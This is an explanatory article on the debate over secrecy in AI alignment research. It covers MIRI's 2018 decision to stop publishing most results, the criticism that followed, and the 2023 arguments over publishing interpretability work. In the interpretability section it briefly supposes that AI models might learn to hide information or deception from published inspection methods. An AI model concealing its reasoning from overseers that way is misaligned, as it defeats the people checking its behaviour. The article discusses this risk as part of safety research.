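# Critiques of secrecy in AI alignment research

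## Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

Some AI safety researchers keep part of their work private because they fear that publishing it would help others build more powerful AI systems. Critics say this secrecy slows safety research and shuts out people who might catch mistakes. Much of the argument goes back to November 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new results private. The argument resumed in 2023 over interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs.

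The work at issue is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and warns that other authors use such terms differently. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research tries to make systems more powerful.

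Alignment research and capabilities research are hard to separate. A discovery about how a system learns may help one developer keep it obedient and help another make it stronger. When safety work unintentionally advances capabilities, the effect is called a capabilities externality. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on alignment benchmarks largely tracked a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. This correlation doesn't show whether publishing safety results speeds up capabilities research, but it suggests that work labeled "alignment" can be closely related to capabilities.

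The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true "information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Alignment researchers shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it for the information itself, usually meaning ideas that could speed up AI capabilities.

MIRI's worry best fits Bostrom's category of the idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. He declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, though he thought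 anyone would have to do so before settling on a policy.

### The rule of November 2018

In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI (2018) described itself as a mathematics and computer science research nonprofit whose mission was to maximise the humanitarian benefit of smarter-than-human AI. It expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, up from $2.1 million the year before, and hoped to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. It counted only three other dedicated teams working on technical alignment: one at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

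MIRI's researchers wanted concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely, though they did not expect to produce a recipe for safe AI. They called the search for such concepts deconfusion. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the word with the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares was no longer puzzled, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts and passed them on.

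MIRI had pursued this aim mainly through a mathematical agenda called Agent Foundations. In 2017 it added software experiments to look for new foundations of optimisation that would be transparent from the outset. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI wanted to keep this work private more than any other. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work had "largely failed".

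MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018 in a post titled "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions". Most results found within MIRI would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside". MIRI called this nondisclosed-by-default research. Its researchers now needed a reason to publish, whereas computer scientists routinely make their papers freely available online before any journal has reviewed them.

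Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

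MIRI continued to release some Agent Foundations work under the rule, but cautioned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

### Soares's reasons

Soares signed the post, with a footnote explaining that several MIRI staff had written it together. The stated aim was to convey what he believed about the decision. He did not claim that the argument would lead any rational person in his position to the same policy.

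MIRI's case for not publishing most of its research starts from the need to work quickly. MIRI saw a likely cause of existential catastrophe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. MIRI did not know how long humanity had, so Soares asked which way of working would produce the critical insights soonest.

Soares thought publishing half-formed ideas did little towards that. He drew a comparison with the study of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena through an intuition that he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and compressed them into a few equations that other scientists could use. Soares regarded most of MIRI's research at the time as comparable, at best, to Faraday's notes. Even its finished papers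 found little use. Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, had no practical value to people building machine learning systems, and Soares kept meeting readers of MIRI's papers who had badly misunderstood their purpose. He preferred to wait until the ideas were short and clear. He wrote that he would have been much more reluctant to withhold the work if other researchers had shared MIRI's confusions and cared about them as much.

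Taken alone, this is a reason not to spend time on papers. It gives no reason to stop a visitor from reading the notebook.

Soares also did not want his staff to spend their days explaining and defending themselves. Early scientific work, he argued, has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because isolation lets them develop a new way of dividing up a problem without constantly translating it into the language others already use. He compared this to start-up founders who work in "stealth mode". MIRI also believed that most safety-motivated research activity already aimed at outreach and influence, and that its own strength was working directly on the core problems. Soares did not consider the gain in focus a major reason by itself, but the argument persuaded at least one reader, Ben Pace. Commenting on the forum LessWrong under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions*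 (2018), Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the value of three years spent working alone, and called MIRI's decision "quite sensible".

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The argument for deliberate secrecy, as opposed to neglecting to publish, rests on Soares's claim that nobody can tell in advance what a basic insight will later make possible. He used two comparisons from mathematics to show how much the outcomes could differ.

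One of Soares's examples was interval arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so errors can build up unnoticed over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic instead represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, and every operation returns another such pair. For example, to find the square root of a quantity between 2 and 3, a program computes 1.414… and 1.732…, rounds the first down and the second up, and returns the interval from 1.41 to 1.74, which must contain the true root. Devising the method takes careful thought about rounding errors, but Soares wrote that someone who discovers it runs no risk of speeding up modern matrix multiplications, the operations that take up most of a neural network's running time. If MIRI's insights into alignment were of this sort, they would make AI more trustworthy without making it more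 powerful, and MIRI ought to spread them as widely as it could, especially among the people building the systems.

Probability theory cannot by itself pick out photographs of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Yet probability and statistics were central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, and they still shape how specialists think about their algorithms. Someone who carefully searched the early work on probability for dangerous applications would have found nothing about image recognition. A good theory of how to build optimisers that people can aim at chosen goals might also have applications that are hard to foresee, since explaining what makes optimisation controllable could also show how to get more of it.

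Soares did not know which comparison would fit, and thought the nature of deconfusion made it very hard to tell in advance. He therefore argued for "conservatism and delay on information releases", with delays that might be very long because it can take years to see where an insight leads. Waiting also kept options open, since a group can later publish a withheld result or share it only with other closed safety groups or trusted developers, but cannot make a published result secret again. He acknowledged that delay has drawbacks too, because it leaves others less time to build on a finding and makes it more likely that someone will duplicate the work in the meantime.

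The argument for secrecy weakens if AGI is near. If the deep learning methods of 2018 were already close to producing it, MIRI's abstract concepts would have little time to influence capabilities research. Most of their value would come from direct use on existing kinds of system, so secrecy would protect little. Many people at MIRI found such short timelines plausible, but they disagreed with one another, and Soares was unwilling to commit to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon. Of his reasons for not publishing, the fear of leaks matters most if others have decades to develop an idea, while the wish to save time on exposition matters most if only a few years remain.

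### Closed rooms

The last part of MIRI's case is that expecting to publish can inhibit researchers' thinking. MIRI's staff knew that an alignment idea might also help capabilities, and checking for this took effort they usually hadn't made when an idea first occurred to them. Soares reported that many of them therefore flinched away from having such ideas at all. In his view, alignment and capabilities are so closely related that many insights are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Researchers who consider only what is plainly safe to share thus exclude a large range of ideas, which may include most of the deep ones worth finding.

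Before changing its policy, MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that ideas would go no further except after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with the active support of all present. Researchers said they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. The new policy extended those conditions to most of MIRI's work. Researchers would now check whether an idea was safe to share before MIRI released it publicly, rather than before telling a colleague. Soares wrote that researchers gained from postponing their worries about sharing ideas, even when those worries later looked paranoid or silly.

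Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering. David Manheim, replying to Pace on LessWrong, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing in public how to prevent an attack because the discussion might give someone the idea. He wrote that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

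The evidence that closed-door sessions helped is what MIRI's researchers, including Soares, said about their own thinking. Soares did not report how many ideas the sessions produced or compare them with similar sessions held in the open. Retreats also differ from ordinary weeks in ways other than secrecy. In 2020, MIRI attributed much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and fixed length.

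### The costs MIRI conceded

Soares then listed five ways the policy would make MIRI's work harder. He expected these difficulties to be substantial, and they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

The first drawback was that recruiting would be harder, because a group that shares less has fewer chance collaborations that show who works well together. This was the only drawback that MIRI promised to work hard to offset, and it already had programs for this. It co-ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, took six interns and thirty summer fellows in 2018, and helped some programmers take time off to retrain.

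MIRI would also help researchers elsewhere less, because it would no longer share useful insights as they arose. Soares was "not presently very worried" about this because he thought the early ideas were of little use to outsiders. He made an exception for the few people outside MIRI who were pursuing deconfusion themselves. He called losing the chance to collaborate with them "a real cost and not worth dismissing", and suggested they get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

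MIRI expected to bear the other three drawbacks in full. It would receive less scientific feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere. Raising money would be harder, because donors cannot easily judge work they cannot see. Keeping secrets would also be a social and logistical burden. The fundraising difficulty looked manageable at the time, since MIRI had raised about $4.3 million between January and late November 2018 and had enough in reserve for roughly a year and a half of spending.

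Soares weighed these drawbacks against the time saved and the freer thinking, and expected "a significant net speed-up." He had named most of the drawbacks himself, so his critics mainly disagree with him about how serious they are. In the first replies on LessWrong, Pace accepted the argument about focus but still judged the policy a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. The user TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited agency, understood MIRI's reasons but expected it to be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson thought Soares's list had left out trainees. He pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years was probably reading its published work now, both to learn the subject and to find out whether they could do it. For such a reader, he thought, even rough scraps would be worth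 posting once MIRI was confident that they were safe.

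## What critics say closed research groups lose

The fundraising difficulty that MIRI had expected appeared within weeks, in the pseudonymous writer Larks's annual review of AI safety organisations for prospective donors. He read what each group had published that year and compared it with its budget. He found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018 beyond some explanatory posts and joint papers, and planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

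Larks thought openness about building AGI was harmful, and that if saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it. But he was concerned that outsiders could not tell why a group published nothing. Its findings might be dangerous, but it might also have found nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or be hiding misconduct. In his 2019 review, he granted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but he added that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless projects.

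A funder who supports anyone claiming to have important secrets will attract charlatans, but refusing to fund any secret work gives researchers a financial reason to reveal hazardous information.

Larks considered several remedies. Donors could fund secret research by people whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, though he didn't think MIRI's staff, or those of many other organisations, met that standard. Or major donors could become insiders, read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. MIRI had not told him of any such arrangement. Small donors would then depend on the judgement of one or two readers, but those readers would at least not be on MIRI's payroll. He also raised the possibility that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without revealing the hazardous ideas.

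He worried about recruits as well as money. He thought a research field grows because interesting open problems attract curious people, and solutions then give the field the prestige to attract more. A group that hides its best work makes the whole field look unproductive to people choosing a career.

### How much checking did openness bring?

Ben Pace, who had called MIRI's decision sensible in 2018, replied to Larks's 2019 review. He found it funny that Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research, then complained in the next paragraph that it was hiding the best research. But a donor who cannot tell which is true has reason to worry about both possibilities.

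Pace mainly argued that the policy had removed very little outside scrutiny, because MIRI had received little to begin with. Most of academia and industry had ignored its work when it was open. MIRI had once prepared a stack of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field sprang up around them, and Pace recalled that hardly anyone read them or built on them. A few outsiders did engage, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, but they mostly said they did not see why the approach would work. Pace doubted they would ever have proved that it failed. His support for MIRI had always depended on whether he trusted its leaders to think clearly.

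Pace also doubted that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result, so its caution predated the secrecy policy. Soares had reported solving the first version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI system could justifiably trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Soares had not published the solution, but Pace took his word for it.

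Another commenter, giving an example of when outside checking had mattered, recalled that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had asked people to evaluate MIRI's work and made a substantial grant because they liked the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work. Pace wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results because one public result had changed a major funder's mind.

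He called secrecy "pretty bad" for public discussion, because people worried about AI had noticed good reasons to stop thinking aloud but had not planned how the discussion would continue once they stopped.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, proposed a simpler rule, under which donors would judge an organisation only by its public output. She compared secret research to management overheads, which donors would rather not pay for, though a charity that has them may still be the best available. Her rule protects donors from charlatans, because a group gets no credit for work it keeps secret. It does less about the incentive that worried Larks, because if only public work earns money, a group whose most valuable findings are dangerous still has a reason to publish them.

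### The main secret project fails

Both reviews appeared while MIRI's main secret project was still running. In December 2019 MIRI wrote that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. Larks gave this little weight because he thought differences between such self-assessments mostly reflected how salesmanlike each organisation was. Pace considered an unflattering report more informative. He wrote that without it, he would have feared learning years later that MIRI had long thought the research was doomed.

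A year later, MIRI announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million across the whole organisation that year, including pandemic relocations. Open Philanthropy had contributed $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the support MIRI reported receiving. MIRI was therefore relying mostly on one large donor, as Larks's scheme would require, though this does not show that anyone at Open Philanthropy had read the secret work.

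The outcome fits Larks's suspicion that silence might conceal a lack of success. But MIRI reported the failure itself, a year after admitting to disappointing results, which counts in its favour.

The evidence that secrecy caused the failure is much weaker. Soares could not say whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Nobody ran an open version of the project for comparison, and ambitious open research often fails too. Outside critics might have spotted a flaw in the theory early, but they could have done little if the problem was too hard.

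Secrecy limited what other researchers could learn from MIRI's attempt. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls MIRI's secrecy understandable, but complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. Soares had described the project's goal in general terms, but a researcher with a similar idea would need to know where his team got stuck.

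### A request for harmless facts

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter on the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours worked, the general type of project, whether it was still running, and any later effects. The commenter wrote that withholding most work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to ask the public for money.

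Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy and that MIRI had other reasons for not publishing exhaustive accounts of its work. He said MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. He added that donors who wanted to buy a clearly specified product should give MIRI less.

The commenter pointed out that other charities with shifting programmes still answered such questions, and asked which projects had succeeded and which had been reasonable failures. Sabien, now giving a personal opinion, counted the Agent Foundations work and a recent book about the dangers of AI as clear successes. Sabien thought the "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet for an ambitious, speculative idea that occupied many people, but said it had produced essentially nothing. Sabien also thought that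 MIRI estimated its own chances fairly accurately, and that its smaller and clearer projects worked out more often, but could not offer a comparison that would help an outsider judge future projects.

These answers gave donors some information, but not the hours or costs the commenter had asked for. It is hard to see how the number of hours spent on an abandoned project could help anyone build a more powerful AI. By Sabien's account, MIRI was protecting its flexibility, which is a different reason from the one it gave for its 2018 policy. A donor cannot easily tell which reason applies.

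### Secrecy between colleagues

A research field can become insular without any rule of secrecy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers are pushed out of universities and into companies because leading AI models are expensive to train and their developers control access to them. Critics of MIRI complained more narrowly that its rules stopped people from talking even to colleagues who shared its concerns.

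Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) says MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran reasoning workshops.) Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

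She was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. The stated reason was that serious discussion of timing in her community would itself bring AI closer. She later published such forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. Despite her criticisms, she wrote that she was not sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia.

Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy in November 2018, so her account is not evidence of that policy's effects. If her memory is right, MIRI already had internal restrictions before then. Soares's best argument for closed research is that people think more freely when everyone in the room can hear everything. Researchers lose much of that benefit if they may not ask what a colleague is doing.

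In a sequel, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that the secrecy was hard to question because MIRI withheld the information needed to judge whether it was necessary. Employees therefore faced the same problem Larks had described. She recalled being constantly encouraged to think about the harm that publishing might do, but not about the benefits of publishing or the harm of concealment. She thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, and that this would lose the race to make AI safe before others made it powerful.

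Soares replied to the first post that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He recalled the researchers themselves wanting some closed projects, then arguing about whether a project's leader could keep its results, direction and even membership list private. He had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, hoping to get them back to their research. Taylor answered that she had heard the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and that MIRI might have changed it after she objected. A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR agreed that several people had legitimate grievances, but attributed their own unhappiness there to ordinary workplace matters that Taylor had not raised. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed Taylor's account of what had caused mental health problems in the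 community, and she defended it in the sequel.

Another reader, Zack Davis, thought that secrecy among colleagues defeated MIRI's purpose. He argued that if MIRI wanted people who understood the danger to stay ahead of those who did not, it needed them to be as productive as possible, which meant letting them talk without asking an executive. A commenter familiar with classified work replied that such rules were normal in military and intelligence organisations, where staff may not discuss certain projects even within a small team unless the listener needs to know. Another explained that even trustworthy people occasionally let things slip, so limiting what each person knows limits the damage.

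One commenter suggested that groups design a secrecy policy before they have anything to protect, because it may be too late, or too risky, to start once they realise they have a dangerous secret. Starting early also lets them find flaws in the rules while little is at stake.

This is a good argument for having some rules early, but not for the rule Taylor described. She pointed out that a ban on asking about projects hid only who was working on a secret one, and a rival could learn very little about AI from knowing that. MIRI could have let people say their project was secret without saying what it was. That would have protected the same ideas and left everyone else free to talk.

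### A closed team in 2022 and 2023

Better evidence about lost feedback comes from a small team that worked at MIRI after the policy was in place. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), two LessWrong users interviewed Kwa, who had joined the team in September 2022. The team hoped to find basic insights into how an idealised goal-directed mind would work. Soares mentored it for about one week in six.

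Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious" about sharing. Its members feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up capabilities work there. Late in the project they talked to an outside researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for there to be easy discoveries left to make. Kwa's account is direct testimony that outside criticism would have changed what a researcher did, and the debate over the 2020 failure includes no such testimony.

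The rules were also hard to apply. Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Since the aim was to learn his way of thinking, they could rarely tell which ideas were his and which were theirs. Sharing anything first required a long conversation about which insight came from which, so they had little reason to try. Soares later commented that he had set up the agreement so that the team would defer on confidentiality to one of its members, Vivek Hebbar, rather than to him, though he conceded that some members might not have been told this.

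When asked what evidence had justified such caution, Kwa gave very rough numbers. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he guessed a 15% chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and 50% if members talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% to 7.5%. His earlier estimate of a 45% chance of usefulness gives about 7% to 22.5%. He added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. Even a small risk could outweigh the benefits of a project that was itself unlikely to succeed.

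Kwa blamed the team's difficulties on its inexperience, infrequent meetings and trouble communicating with Soares, as well as on secrecy. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life.

Kwa would have reversed the order of MIRI's policy. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so a team could work in public until it began producing impressive results and then go private. That way it would get criticism when it was most likely to be stuck. The plan depends on a team recognising a dangerous idea in time, and in 2018 Soares had doubted that anyone could.

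## The 2023 debate over publishing interpretability research

According to Pace, few outsiders had built on MIRI's work, so they lost little from its secrecy. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had more to lose from secrecy in 2023. Their field was small and growing fast, with a public literature, and they studied the same kind of networks that AI companies were competing to improve.

Developers design a neural network's training, but they do not write the procedure the network ends up following. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the outputs are good, and it can succeed without anyone knowing why those numbers work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes one common approach as reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, hypothesize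 what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and his colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms that nobody had designed into it. The method in effect treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating around a circle.

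Larger networks are much harder to analyze, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns of activity.

Knowing how a machine works often helps people improve it. Sharkey and colleagues list better network design among the practical goals of understanding neural networks, and expect that such understanding could lead to more efficient architectures and better training. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that this has already happened. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to examine what an image-recognition network had learned, and used it to find a better network. Potts also credits interpretability with improvements to newer designs, including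 the H3 architecture. But he counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability, so his examples cover much more than reverse engineering.

### What publishing could gain and give away

The dispute reached LessWrong in April 2023, when Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether the field's findings could advance capabilities faster than alignment.

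The case for publishing was that alignment is probably hard, so solving it will take many people who can build on one another's work. Publishing also reaches newcomers and people with few connections, who never see documents that circulate only among friends. It helps researchers get noticed by employers and funders, and it shows academics that the field exists. Authors who expect strangers to read a result explain it better and check it more carefully, and those readers may find mistakes.

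Later work on group operations, a family of calculations that includes clock arithmetic, shows how such correction can happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one team published an explanation in 2023 of how small networks learn these operations. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. The later teams could find these gaps because the earlier explanations were public.

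Hobbhahn and Chan then described how publishing might aid capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could also make it more powerful. They knew of no case where this had happened, although a design called SoLU had made networks easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. A finding might also give a capabilities researcher an idea. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a language model that recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Two recent capabilities papers had cited that study as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. Finally, better interpretability tools could shorten each round of trial and error, since a developer who can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

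Hobbhahn and Chan thought that, apart from those two papers, interpreting networks had contributed very little to capabilities, and that most advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error. This didn't reassure them much, because they suspected that the more insight a tool gives, the more useful it is for both safety and capabilities. The field might have looked harmless only because it was too undeveloped to be useful to anyone.

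They also expected a few publishing decisions to account for most of the impact. Most papers change little, but the one that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, changed the field. A breakthrough on superposition might help researchers understand a language model's computations, but also reduce the computing power such models need by a factor of ten. A group that has published five minor results without harm therefore has little evidence that a major one will be safe to publish.

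Hobbhahn and Chan gave less weight to some other risks. Developers might train their models to pass published tests for deception, and so miss kinds of deception that nobody had thought to test for. Future AI systems might also read about how researchers inspect them. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that capable models could learn to hide information from published methods. They also warn that attackers could use a published analysis to get around a model's safeguards, and advise researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. But they oppose general restrictions on interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and discover failures. Their discussion concerns attacks on models, so it does not settle whether publishing speeds up capabilities progress.

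Even if publishing interpretability research advances AI capabilities, withholding it might be worse. Hobbhahn and Chan considered the possibility that deception by AI systems will cause a catastrophe that only an understanding of a model's internal reasoning can prevent. Spreading interpretability would then be worth some gain in capabilities. They also thought it might be safer for models to improve because people understand them than through scale and guesswork. But they expected other developers to modify any new, more interpretable architecture by trial and error, making it harder to interpret again.

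### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work. They recommended differential publishing, in which researchers decide how widely to share each result by weighing how much it helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. Researchers would first show work with high potential to advance capabilities only to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish work with low potential widely.

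The smallest audience they described was a circle of colleagues who receive a private document and keep it confidential. A post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, reaches more people, an unusually large share of whom care about alignment. Academics rarely count blog posts as research, so an author who wants their attention needs at least a paper on the preprint server arXiv. Publishing at a leading conference reaches the widest and most varied readership. Research can also spread from one audience to another, as when Nanda's work on modular addition circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

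Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default because nobody can reliably take back a published idea. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, since these can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Probes, which test whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, seemed less risky to them, and finding one more circuit, a group of parts that together carry out some computation, seemed to carry very little risk. They suggested that researchers who were unsure ask someone more senior, and told beginners working without a mentor not to worry much.

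This advice works best for minor results, which can help alignment and capabilities to different degrees. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the two benefits rise together. If so, a finding that greatly helps alignment will usually greatly help capabilities too, and comparing the benefits gives a researcher little guidance. Sharing such findings only with a trusted circle would also keep them from newcomers, who were among those publishing was meant to help. And a researcher has to judge the danger before anyone has tried to use the result. Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that this was often hard, and the same difficulty had led Soares to make secrecy the default at MIRI.

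### Five opinions

Hobbhahn and Chan also published the opinions of five people, who disagreed widely. One, identified only as Richard, thought it "really straightforwardly good" to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Richard thought the danger was very small compared with other problems, and suspected that objectors were mostly following a moral rule against contributing to AI capabilities rather than estimating the consequences.

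Nanda also wanted a large, open field, including academics who were excited about capabilities, and accepted that such a field could not meet a no-harm standard. He thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish it, and that most research that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. He hoped the field would reward people for understanding models, and would be sad if status came from making them perform better. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he found worrying about every indirect effect paralysing, and thought newcomers worried far too much, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance".

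Stephen Casper, another researcher, pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those methods. He also questioned why people were singling out interpretability when reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was already changing the world. He thought it would often be better not to do work that was too risky to publish, and that anyone who did it should have no stake in any resulting profits.

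Nanda and Casper would have researchers make the main decision, whether to pursue a project, before anyone has a dangerous result to hide. This avoids most of the burdens of secrecy, but researchers would have to recognise a dangerous project at the start, which Nanda conceded can be hard, and make enough progress on alignment without the projects they had ruled out.

A fourth contributor, identified only as Lucius, doubted that anyone could. Lucius thought that alignment probably required understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by hand and without any training. Developers had found existing architectures mostly by guesswork, so people with that much understanding could probably design far better ones. Lucius therefore wanted researchers to set up vetting, confidentiality agreements and norms of secrecy early, rather than after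 they had a dangerous insight, when time would be shortest.

If he had had "magic coordination powers", Soares would have gone further and created a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with one another but not with the rest of the world. They would promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use that knowledge wisely. Such a community could offer its members far more criticism than Kwa's small team had received, but the risk of a leak would grow with each additional member.

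Soares (2023) was more moderate about the present in a separate post that spring, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that keeping its work private would slow its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to matter to stumble on serious capabilities improvements "before it saves us", and thought it would need to go private before then. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private, and left interpretability researchers to weigh the trade-off in their own field. His timetable resembles Kwa's and likewise depends on researchers recognising a dangerous result in time.

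One commenter on Soares's post suggested that interpretability research, though harmless so far, might not stay that way. Most architectural advances had seemed to come from tinkering, but tinkering becomes more expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest-developing systems may come from teams that share freely and assume that more capable AI will turn out aligned.

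### Arguments in the comments

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post favoured openness, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities and the commenter thought publishing would help the smaller field more relative to its size. The commenter would withhold a result for a specific reason, as physicists had once withheld some nuclear research, but thought it pointless to stop publishing physics just because someone might somehow use it to build a bomb.

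Another commenter answered that both kinds of research draw on the same knowledge. A theory of neural networks would probably not divide neatly into one part for building powerful AI and another for directing it, just as quantum mechanics does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. The commenter argued that current tools were safe to publish only because they revealed so little. If researchers understood the Go-playing program AlphaGo well enough to rewrite by hand its method for choosing moves, that understanding would probably also advance capabilities greatly. The commenter expected anyone who solved alignment to learn most of what it takes to build powerful AI along the way.

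The argument from numbers holds if both fields can use a finding about equally well. If capabilities researchers can use it more easily, their numbers become a reason for caution, because more people will be looking for a way to exploit it. The argument also weakens as interpretability succeeds. When someone asked whether to publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network, the argument's proponent was unsure, because the main benefit of publishing was to speed up interpretability research, which such a tool would have more or less finished.

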